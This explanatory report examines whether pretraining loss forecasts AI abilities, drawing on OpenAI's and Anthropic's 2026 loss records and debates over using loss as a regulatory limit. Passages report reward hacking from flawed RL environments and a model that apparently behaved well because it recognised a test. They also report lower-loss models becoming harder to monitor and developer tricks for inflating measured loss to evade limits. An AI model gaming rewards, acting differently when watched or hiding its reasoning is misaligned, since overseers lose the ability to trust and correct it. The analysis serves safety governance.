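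The best evidence that loss can rank models from different families comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They tested 31 public base models from many organisations on 12 benchmarks for general knowledge, coding and maths. They measured loss in bits per character on recent text that the models were unlikely to have seen, using web pages for knowledge, Python code for coding and academic papers for maths.

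Average score fell almost linearly as loss rose, with a correlation of −0.93. Scores typically differed from the line by 3.1 percentage points. If these errors are independent and normally distributed, then when two models' losses imply scores two points apart, the model predicted to do worse would score higher about one time in three. With a predicted gap of ten points, that falls to about one time in ninety. The study included models from about 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

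Huang and colleagues also left three of Alibaba's Qwen models out of the maths fit, because these had probably seen questions from the benchmarks' training sets and perhaps from the test sets. The three scored above the line, as did DeepSeek's coding models on coding tests. Training on material close to a test can raise the score without a comparable drop in loss on other text. A developer's choice of training data can therefore move a model off the line, whether or not the developer intends it.

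The correlation also depends on the text used to measure loss. Huang and colleagues found a much weaker correlation when they compared maths scores with loss on ordinary web pages, or general knowledge scores with loss on code. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) questions whether the linear relationship holds for code in general, since code follows much stricter rules than ordinary language.

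Lourie and colleagues found in 2025 that the choice of text used to measure loss can reverse a comparison between models. They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, both large collections of mostly web text. At the same loss on C4, the two groups had the same scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, but at the same loss on program code, the models trained on C4 appeared much better. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, changing the text reversed which group seemed ahead at a given loss. Across families, the ranking claim therefore holds for large differences if the text resembles the tasks. If the text is a poor match, the ranking may reflect the choice of text more than the models' abilities.

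The threshold claim is even weaker across model families. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found a separate curve for each training dataset, so the same loss on ordinary text corresponded to different losses on the test answers. When Hu and colleagues applied their S-shaped curves to families with different data and designs, the errors were about four times as large as for new runs of the original models.

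Huang's straight line seems to contradict this, since models from many developers had similar scores at similar losses. The scores probably lined up because the models' training data was similar and the loss was measured on text matched to each ability, which made it closer to a test of that ability. Under those conditions, loss predicts an average score to within a few points. Otherwise, a target loss taken from one developer's models doesn't apply to another's, and it may not apply to the same developer's new models if the training data changes.

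## What do the loss records published by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show?

Pretraining loss was still falling at both companies in late 2026. The decline accelerated sharply at OpenAI early that year, while at Anthropic it was much closer to steady. Neither record is good evidence that forecasters can predict a specific ability from a loss. Leading labs had rarely published such data before, so most earlier tests of the link between loss and ability relied on open models.

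### OpenAI's landmarks

Pachocki published OpenAI's record on 22 November 2026. Pachocki acknowledged that it shows competitors more clearly where the company stands, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. All the losses are for the same held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. The landmarks below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other values come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of both companies' records.

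| Base model of | Loss (nats per token) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |
| Pachocki's window for further transformative capabilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed from 2023 to late 2025. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 on this measure, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is far below GPT-5.2's.

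Pachocki's third landmark is a model with a loss of about 0.76 that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He thinks a similar wave of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

### The break in early 2026

Cotra and Denain plotted the losses against release date and fitted two straight lines, which meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year before then and by about 0.156 nats a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. According to these lines, loss fell more in the nine months from February to November 2026 (about 0.12 nats) than in the three years before February (about 0.07 nats). They left out the unreleased model, which would have made the second line steeper.

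With only 13 models, the ratio depends on how one fits the lines. METR now puts it between about 4 and 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

If compute grows steadily, a scaling law predicts that loss will fall more and more slowly. Under the 2022 Chinchilla constants, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining reducible loss, so each increase lowers loss by less than the one before. For loss to fall faster, OpenAI must have increased compute faster than before or found better algorithms or data. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, which would help separate these explanations.

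The size of the improvement also depends on the irreducible loss, which Pachocki concedes is unknown. The table shows how much extra compute it would take to lower the loss from 0.90, roughly the level of GPT-4o and o3, to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, assuming OpenAI's models followed Chinchilla's exponent.

| Assumed floor (nats) | Fall in reducible loss | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
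| 0 | 15% | 3 times |
| 0.3 | 23% | 5.5 times |
| 0.6 | 46% | 57 times |

The chart shows a break in total loss, but how surprising the break is depends on the floor. A threefold increase over more than a year would be unremarkable, while a 57-fold increase would need a special explanation.

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had described a model from around March 2026, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. March is close to the bend in METR's chart. gw suggests that OpenAI then used compute it already had for a few larger training runs, close together and possibly overlapping. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation against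 which others should be judged.

The two interpretations imply different dates for released models to reach Pachocki's window. If they keep improving at METR's post-break rate, they will reach 0.70 around April 2027. If 2026 was a one-off catch-up, the average since GPT-3.5, about 0.057 nats a year, may be a better guide, and it puts the date near the end of 2027. At the pre-2026 rate, the date would be 2029. The unreleased model was already at 0.732 in November 2026, so OpenAI could have a model inside the window well before it releases one.

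### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's record on 4 December 2026 in reply to Pachocki. 机器之心 gives these values:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
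| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Fable 5.2's loss is less than a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's, but Fable 5.2 may not be better at predicting text. Each company measures loss on its own code, one codebase may be more repetitive than the other, and the tokenizers may differ. For these reasons, *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, reports that the slopes of the two loss curves can be compared, but not their levels.

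The yearly rate at which loss falls also depends on the tokenizer. If a tokenizer split every token in two, the loss per token would halve, and so would its yearly fall. The safest comparison is between each company's recent rate and its own earlier rate, because the ratio of the two would stay the same.

From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, it fell by about 0.031 a year using 机器之心's September date for Fable 5.2, or about 0.022 using the date of Anthropic's announcement in November. Replacing Fable 5.2 with the unreleased model raises the recent rate to 0.043, about twice the earlier rate. For Anthropic's released models, the rate of decline therefore rose by about half at most, while for OpenAI's it rose several times.

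According to Techkoll, METR similarly thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI's had been relatively flat before. This fits gw's explanation that OpenAI was catching up after a stall, since Anthropic had not stalled. It is also modest evidence against a sudden improvement in methods across the industry, which should have made both companies' losses fall much faster.

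### Doubts about the measurements

Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced its cl100k tokenizer, which had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, with o200k, which has about 200,000. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this change.

A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If the new tokenizer used 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be 0.859 in the old units, and an uncorrected chart would hide about 0.045 nats of progress. Correcting for this would raise the earlier rate of decline from 0.022 to about 0.036 nats a year and shrink the 2026 acceleration from about sevenfold to about fourfold. Some acceleration would remain unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again in 2026.

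The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the chart might be a measurement artefact. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase calls this unlikely but possible, noting that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out data. A small sample distorts comparisons between models less than it distorts the absolute values, because every model predicts the same difficult lines. But a small sample from one codebase may represent only a narrow range of programming, and a model could improve more on that range than on code in general.

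Ord also objected that newer models train on more code. If OpenAI increased the share of code in its training data, loss on code could fall quickly while loss on other text hardly changed. This is realistic, since Raschka gives choosing how much code to include as an example of the unglamorous work that can still improve pretraining.

Ivanov tested how much the choice of text matters, using the base models of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured their loss on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all newer than the models' training data. The three losses correlated strongly, and the main result changed little whichever one Ivanov used. Ivanov concluded that Ord's objection probably doesn't matter much.

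This is reassuring about code as a general measure, but less so about OpenAI's chart. Ivanov's models range from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and larger models tend to predict every kind of text better, which produces a strong correlation even if some developers favour code. Each of Ivanov's three measures also combined three datasets, while OpenAI uses a single codebase. Losses on single datasets didn't always correlate as strongly. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the same 13 models' losses on ordinary prose.

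METR's use of release dates adds a smaller uncertainty. A developer that shortens the time between pretraining a model and releasing it will appear to make faster progress. Dating each loss by when its pretraining run ended would remove this effect.

### Testing the forecast claim

Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which losses challenges the claim that loss can be used to forecast abilities. Answering it would require a prediction made before the abilities appeared, and OpenAI's landmarks are not such predictions.

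If a forecaster in 2023 had known the losses of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they might have expected another improvement of similar importance at 0.83 nats, because GPT-4's loss was 0.08 nats below GPT-3.5's. But they could not have told from those two losses what a model at 0.83 could do. They would also have missed the reasoning models, which arrived while the loss was still about 0.90.

If loss were a sufficient guide to ability, Epoch's capability index should rise faster at the same times that loss falls faster. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still active in late 2026, describes a roughly twofold acceleration in OpenAI's index scores in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at that time. When its loss began falling faster in 2026, neither Epoch's index nor METR's own capability index showed a matching acceleration, according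 to Techkoll.

On 5 December, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a possible explanation for why the index kept rising steadily while the loss suddenly fell faster. They think models also differ in how effectively they use many output tokens, for example by writing out their reasoning. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores even if the base model's loss barely changes. OpenAI's progress may have relied more on this skill in some periods and more on lower loss in others.

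According to Techkoll, METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports, and this one is only a hypothesis. If it is right, lower loss still makes models more capable, but a forecaster also has to predict how well the models will use their output tokens, and neither company's loss record includes that information.

Pachocki's window is the first chance to test a forecast made in advance, but the forecast is worded too vaguely to be proved wrong. A better test would list specific tasks that no model can yet do, give the expected success rate at a loss of 0.70, and specify the standard of post-training. It should also compare the forecast with one based only on the date. Loss and ability have both improved over time, so a forecast based on loss could look accurate just because models got better every year.

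### When loss becomes a limit

Pachocki published the record as part of a proposal to slow AI development. Developers would agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. According to 机器之心, he uses loss because it sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. It may also provide warning of abilities nobody has tested for, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

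Loss also has an advantage over training compute. Laws in California and New York define frontier models using a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan explains that algorithms have improved so quickly that loss now predicts a model's capabilities much better than compute does. A compute threshold could therefore miss the most capable models. The same problem affects any forecast that converts a target loss into compute using a scaling law from 2022, as the Direct Approach does.

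The main difficulty is that developers would gain from a higher measured loss. Larsen and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, since it could express almost anything without that letter. But if the model gives zero probability to a token that actually comes next in the text, its loss on that token is −log 0, which is infinite, and so is its average loss over the whole text.

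A less extreme version would still evade a limit. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z, and a developer trains the model to give each such token a probability of 10^−100. The loss on each would be about 230 nats, which would add 0.23 to the average. A model at GPT-6.2 Astra's level would then score 0.99, the same as GPT-3.5, though it would predict all other tokens as well as before.

An auditor would easily catch this trick by looking at the loss on individual tokens, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler versions. They suggest that auditors read the pretraining algorithms and datasets, and perhaps give the model some extra training to bring out any ability the developer has hidden.

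机器之心 lists several less obvious methods from Kaplan's post. A developer could change how the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, falls towards the end of training. It could add another objective to next-token prediction, or train a text diffusion model, which refines a whole passage instead of predicting one token at a time. It could also let the format of its training data become less like that of the test set. Each change could raise the measured loss without making the model less capable after reinforcement learning.

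Developers might make some of these changes for legitimate reasons. Larsen and colleagues ask whether training models to predict several tokens at once, or adopting an unusual tokenizer, would count as manipulation. An auditor could find such a change and still not know whether it broke the rules.

Kaplan argues that the incentives are worse for loss than for a broad capability score. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a developer gives up almost nothing by raising it. To lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor is more likely to catch the lie. The argument is convincing for products on sale but weaker for models that a company uses only internally, because no customer would notice if their scores were too low.

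Manipulation would also make loss less useful for forecasting. Developers wanted low loss from 2022 to 2026, so they had little reason to inflate the figures in those records. Under a limit on loss, two models with the same reported loss could differ in ability because one developer had deliberately raised its number. The relationships that forecasters found in the older data might then no longer hold.

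Kaplan's other two objections concern reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect this stage of training, so a loss limit set between those of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Developers under a limit might also train smaller base models and rely on more intensive reinforcement learning, or even move next-token prediction into that stage.

Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous than better pretraining. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in how one of them rewards a model can teach the model to pursue high scores by unwanted means. As evidence, he gives scores for misaligned behaviour (lower is better) from an automated audit of four models that went through post-training together.

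| Model, from smallest to largest | Misaligned behaviour score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The models with stronger pretraining behaved better, but Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved well. The comparison doesn't include the case that worries him, in which a developer compensates for a weak base model with much more reinforcement learning.

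OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. This is a safety argument for limiting pretraining. Kaplan accepts it, but expects monitoring models to improve as well, and still considers it riskier to limit only pretraining.

Larsen and colleagues agree that a limit on loss would be incomplete. They think existing base models may be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. A limit could at most halve the speed of progress, according to Ivanov's figures for open models. But Larsen and colleagues see this incompleteness as a reason to add other limits. They think the proposal would be harmful only if it displaced better measures, and they consider it more likely to lead to such measures than to displace them.

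Their larger worry is that companies would keep discovering better pretraining algorithms without using them. If someone leaked or stole these methods, or a company broke the agreement, capabilities could quickly catch up with the earlier trend, so they would also limit research on such algorithms. They note that almost every way of slowing AI has a version of this problem, and that the benefit of the extra time may outweigh the harm from faster progress later.

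Pachocki's remaining concerns seem manageable to Larsen and colleagues. A third party could build a shared test set so that regulators could compare companies, although Pachocki's post doesn't say who would judge compliance. The unknown loss floor makes it hard to choose a loss at which to stop, but this matters little to Larsen and colleagues because they think development should slow down now.

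Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with measures such as a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to that of employees, to test unreleased models. Kaplan also supports a delay of some days before a company uses a new frontier model for its own AI research, which would leave time to check abilities that the model's loss didn't predict.

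## How much do post-training and reasoning change what a given loss can do?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, models with almost the same pretraining loss have differed by 10 to 22 points on a capability index, mainly because of post-training and written reasoning. That is about the gap between models a year or two apart. A target loss therefore indicates a given ability only for a specified standard of post-training and amount of computing per task.

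### Why ability can rise while loss stays the same

Post-training can't change a loss measured on the base model, but it can greatly change the model's answers, because a base model imitates every kind of text that might follow a prompt. The table shows invented probabilities for a prompt containing a maths problem.

| What the base model writes next | Probability | Share with the correct answer |
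|---|---|---|
| A careful worked solution | 2% | 90% |
| A quick answer | 38% | 10% |
| Another exercise, or unrelated text | 60% | 0% |

This model answers correctly 5.6% of the time. Fine-tuning it on examples of careful solutions could raise that to almost 90% without teaching it any mathematics. The loss would barely change, because raising the probability of a careful solution from 2% to nearly 100% reduces it by only 3.9 nats per answer, or about 0.004 nats per token for a 1,000-token answer.

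Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, and many versions also penalise the model for moving far from its starting point. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and λ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

new odds of a correct answer = old odds × e^(1/λ)

With λ at 0.16, the factor is about 500, and the example model's success rate rises from 5.6% to about 97%. An answer that started with a probability of one in a billion would still have a probability of only about one in two million.

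Reinforcement learning can make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. If it lowers the probability the model assigns to a quick answer from 38% to 1%, the model's loss is 3.6 nats higher whenever a real author gives one.

Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, helps for a different reason. A transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it may not be able to solve a problem with 20 dependent steps without writing them out. If it writes out the steps and gets each one right 98% of the time, it will get all 20 right about 67% of the time. Chain of thought doesn't affect pretraining loss, because the model has to predict each token of an existing text without writing out its reasoning first. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI's post on its loss record also states that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce perplexity.

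Written reasoning uses inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on a task. A model can also use inference compute to make many attempts and keep one that passes a check, such as a test suite for a program. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

### Equal losses and different scores

Kaplan compares models on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind Epoch's index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It uses item response theory, which testing experts developed to compare people who had taken different exams. In a simple form,

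expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with ability. Fitting all the models and benchmarks together makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test. For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an α of 0.1, a model at 127 would score 21% and a model at 149 would score 71%.

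*Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organisation, says Anthropic's adaptation of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few benchmarks link the internal data to the public data, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. The table gives the figures that 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's charts. Losses are comparable only within each company.

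| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

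The score gap between GPT-4o and o3 is too large to come from their difference in loss. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 nats lower. If the lower loss explains all of that gain, each reduction of 0.01 nats adds about 3.6 points, and the 0.002-nat difference between GPT-4o and o3 accounts for less than one point. The other 21 points must come from something else, most plausibly the reinforcement learning that trained o3 to reason at length.

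The claim that a model with lower loss is more capable fails for GPT-4.5 and o3. It also fails, by a small margin, among Anthropic's recent models, where Opus 5.5 has a higher loss than the internal model from August but scores 1.6 points higher.

Anthropic's choice of benchmarks may affect the size of these gaps. Reinforcement learning helps most on tasks with answers that a program can check, such as maths and coding, so an index mostly of such tasks would exaggerate its effect on general ability. But Epoch AI's public index gives similar scores for the two reasoning models, with o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, and their 90% intervals don't overlap.

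Comparisons between the companies are less reliable. Anthropic tested Claude models with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with publicly available settings, so this difference may explain some of the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 176.4.

A straight line through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 predicts a score of 178 for GPT-6.2 Astra from its loss of 0.761, which happens to be within two points of the real score. The same line misses o3 by 21 points, an error that a forecaster who checked only the endpoints would not have seen. GPT-6.2 Astra also benefited from reasoning, so the line probably overstates how much lower loss contributed to its score.

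### How fast ability rises at a fixed loss

Ivanov's study of open-weight models is the best attempt so far to separate the effect of loss from everything else that changes over time. It fits the equation

index score = a + b × loss + c × release date

to 19 reasoning models, using Epoch's public index and each base model's loss, adjusted so that it doesn't depend on the tokenizer. The sample includes every open-weight reasoning model with an index score and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the machine Ivanov used. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.90).

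The coefficient c is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. If two models have the same base-model loss but one came out a year later, the equation predicts that the newer one will score 6.9 points higher. Using Epoch's method, Ivanov found that the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, with a 90% interval of 11.6 to 14.9. The coefficient c is 52% of that rate, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

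Simple changes to the method made little difference. Restricting the sample to one developer had a larger effect, but 52% stayed within the error bars every time.

The 52% reflects more than post-training, because the release date stands in for anything that improves over time without lowering the measured loss. For example, developers may have chosen pretraining data that helps with reasoning but not with predicting web pages, or tuned their models to popular benchmarks. But the estimate also leaves out the jump that came with the first reasoning models, because every model in the sample reasons at length.

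Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over to closed models if developers agreed not to push pretraining loss below a set level. They could then improve only post-training and inference compute, and would probably put more effort into both. Ability at a fixed loss could therefore rise faster than it did when developers could also lower the loss.

Distillation is a reason to expect a difference in the opposite direction too. Developers of open-weight models can train them on the answers of a stronger closed model, which improves them without lowering their base-model loss, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to use.

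The matched models suggest that closed developers have at times moved much faster than Ivanov's rate. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, so the 22-point gain took 11 months, a rate of 24 points a year. At Ivanov's rate, the gain would have been about 6 points. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rate was about 16 points a year. Kaplan chose these examples to show how much loss can miss, so their rates are probably near the top of the range.

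The pace of improvement also seems to change abruptly, and at different times for different developers. According to Epoch AI, after OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic's models showed no such acceleration in 2024, but that their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025.

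Many people attribute that later change to coding agents speeding up AI research. nostalgebraist asks why it couldn't be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. If so, a single rate for the whole industry in 2024 would have been too low for OpenAI and too high for Anthropic, so a forecaster would have to know what stage each developer's post-training had reached.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability or draw it out?

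If post-training only draws out what a base model can already do, pretraining still sets the limit, and a better measure of the base model might reveal that limit. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) tested this premise on maths, coding and visual reasoning problems.

They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving it at least once. Pass@1 measures how reliable the model is, while pass@k with k in the hundreds is closer to a measure of how many problems the model can solve at all.

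The models with reinforcement learning did better when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but their base models did better when k was large. Suppose, for example, that a base model has a 5% chance per attempt on 90% of the problems and no chance on the rest. Reinforcement learning raises the chance to 80% on 70% of the problems but reduces it to zero on the others. With one attempt per problem, the base model would solve 4.5% of the problems on average and the trained model 56%. With many attempts, the base model would approach 90%, while the trained model could not exceed 70%.

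| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 56% |
| 10 | 36% | 70% |
| 30 | 71% | 70% |
| 100 | 89% | 70% |

Training has made this model much more useful, but it now solves fewer kinds of problems. Yue and colleagues also calculated how likely the base models were to produce the trained models' reasoning, and concluded that the base models could already have produced it. Distillation, by contrast, could teach a model new patterns of reasoning from a stronger one. This seriously complicates Ivanov's result, since some of the gains at a fixed loss may have come from other developers' pretraining.

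One weakness of pass@k is that it rewards lucky guesses. If the answers to a maths contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a model guessing at random has about a 63% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,000 attempts. Guessing is much less of a problem for coding, where a program has to pass a set of tests.

The conclusion also depends on how long the reinforcement learning lasts. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper from Nvidia, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for over 2,000 steps on maths, coding, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks the trained model succeeded where the starting model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest on tasks the starting model did badly on. But the starting model had already learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show what reinforcement learning could do with a base model alone.

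More recently, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do if the training tasks get harder in stages.

Stages might matter because easier problems can teach the skills that a harder one requires. Suppose a problem requires four skills in a row, and the model succeeds at each 1% of the time. It will solve the whole problem once in 100 million attempts, so training on that problem alone will almost never produce a reward. On easier problems that need only one of the skills, it will earn a reward about once in 100 attempts. If training on these easier problems raises each skill to 90%, the model will solve the full problem 66% of the time.

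Whether this counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition. A language model gives some probability to every possible string of tokens, so the base model could always have produced the solution, but sampling at any realistic value of k would not have found it. Yue and colleagues' result is good evidence that the reinforcement learning they studied mostly made existing abilities more reliable, but weaker evidence of a permanent limit.

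*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's argument that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. This is compatible with the claim that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, because Yue and colleagues found that limit by sampling a base model hundreds of times, not by measuring its loss. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 did not indicate that a model with almost the same loss would score 22 points higher.

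### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

A model with a lower pretraining loss can also perform worse after post-training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer et al., 2025) calls this catastrophic overtraining. One example is OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, a version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion.

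Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model's performance more sensitive to changes in its parameters, so fine-tuning, which changes them, damages more of what the model learned earlier. The invented figures below show how total loss can fall and then rise as pretraining continues.

| Pretraining tokens | Loss before fine-tuning | Damage from fine-tuning | Loss after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
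| 1 trillion | 2.50 | 0.02 | 2.52 |
| 2 trillion | 2.45 | 0.04 | 2.49 |
| 3 trillion | 2.42 | 0.09 | 2.51 |

A forecaster who knew only the loss before fine-tuning would pick the wrong model. Springer and colleagues found this problem in models of several sizes and designs. Their theory suggests that the problem is worst when the fine-tuning task differs greatly from pretraining, and that it may then be unavoidable even if developers limit how much fine-tuning changes the model.

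The effect is probably small for the largest models. OLMo-1B trained on well over 2,000 tokens per parameter, about a hundred times Chinchilla's 20, and still lost only a few per cent. Springer and colleagues expect it to matter more as developers train smaller models for longer to make them cheaper to run. They don't establish how much its severity depends on the optimizer, the data or the training objective. Their experiments tested fine-tuning, so they don't show whether large-scale reinforcement learning has the same problem.

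### What a lower loss still buys

Pretraining loss still matters. In Ivanov's regression, gains at a fixed loss account for about half of the progress at the open-weight frontier, and falling loss is the obvious explanation for most of the rest.

A better base model should also gain more from reinforcement learning, which can only reward answers that the model produces. Suppose the loss on the tokens of a correct 500-token solution falls by 0.01 nats per token. The model becomes e^5, or about 150, times as likely to write that solution. If the same is true of other correct solutions, a model that used to succeed once in 10,000 attempts will now succeed about once in 70. Training that required too many attempts becomes practical, even though the fall in average loss looks negligible.

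This argument depends on the loss on correct solutions, which average loss may not track. Testing the argument would require giving the same post-training to several base models with different losses and measuring each one before and after. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 are close to such a test, since Anthropic put them through post-training together. Fable 5.2's loss is 0.006 nats lower and its score is 2 points higher. This is consistent with lower loss still helping after post-training, but without scores for the base models, we can't tell which model gained more.

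OpenAI's figures have a similar gap. GPT-4.5's lower loss came with 10 extra points, and o3's reasoning came with 22. If the two gains add up, a model with GPT-4.5's loss and o3's post-training would score 159. A higher score would mean that better base models gain more from reasoning, and a lower one would mean that the two partly substitute for each other. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, but its post-training is newer than o3's, so we can't use its score to tell which is the case.

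Lower loss may also replace some written reasoning, since OpenAI's models could do more tasks without it as their loss fell.

### How a target loss goes out of date

The evidence fits a model in which ability depends on three things:

ability = f(loss, post-training, inference compute)

The simplest version is a sum:

A = a − b·L + P + d·log C

Here L is the base model's loss, P is the number of points that post-training adds, and C is the inference compute per task. The logarithm is a rough approximation. It is reasonable because, when success is rare and a program can check the answers, ten times as many attempts give about ten times the odds of success. Item response theory measures ability in log-odds, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds the same number of points, which is 23 when α is 0.1. Without a reliable way to check answers, extra attempts help much less.

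A plain sum also leaves out the ways in which the inputs affect each other. It can't represent a better base model that gains more from reinforcement learning, or an overtrained one that gains less from fine-tuning. But it is enough to show what happens to a fixed target. Rearranging it gives the loss needed for an ability A*:

L* = (a + P + d·log C − A*) / b

Whenever post-training improves or developers spend more on inference, L* rises, and a model with a higher loss can do the same job.

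We can roughly estimate how quickly this happens from OpenAI's models. If all of GPT-4.5's advantage over GPT-4o came from loss, one nat would be worth about 357 points. The same assumption for GPT-6.2 Astra and o3 gives 194 points. At Ivanov's rate of 6.9 points a year, the target loss would therefore rise by about 0.020 to 0.036 nats a year, whereas Pachocki's whole window for further transformative capabilities, from 0.68 to 0.70, is only 0.02 nats wide.

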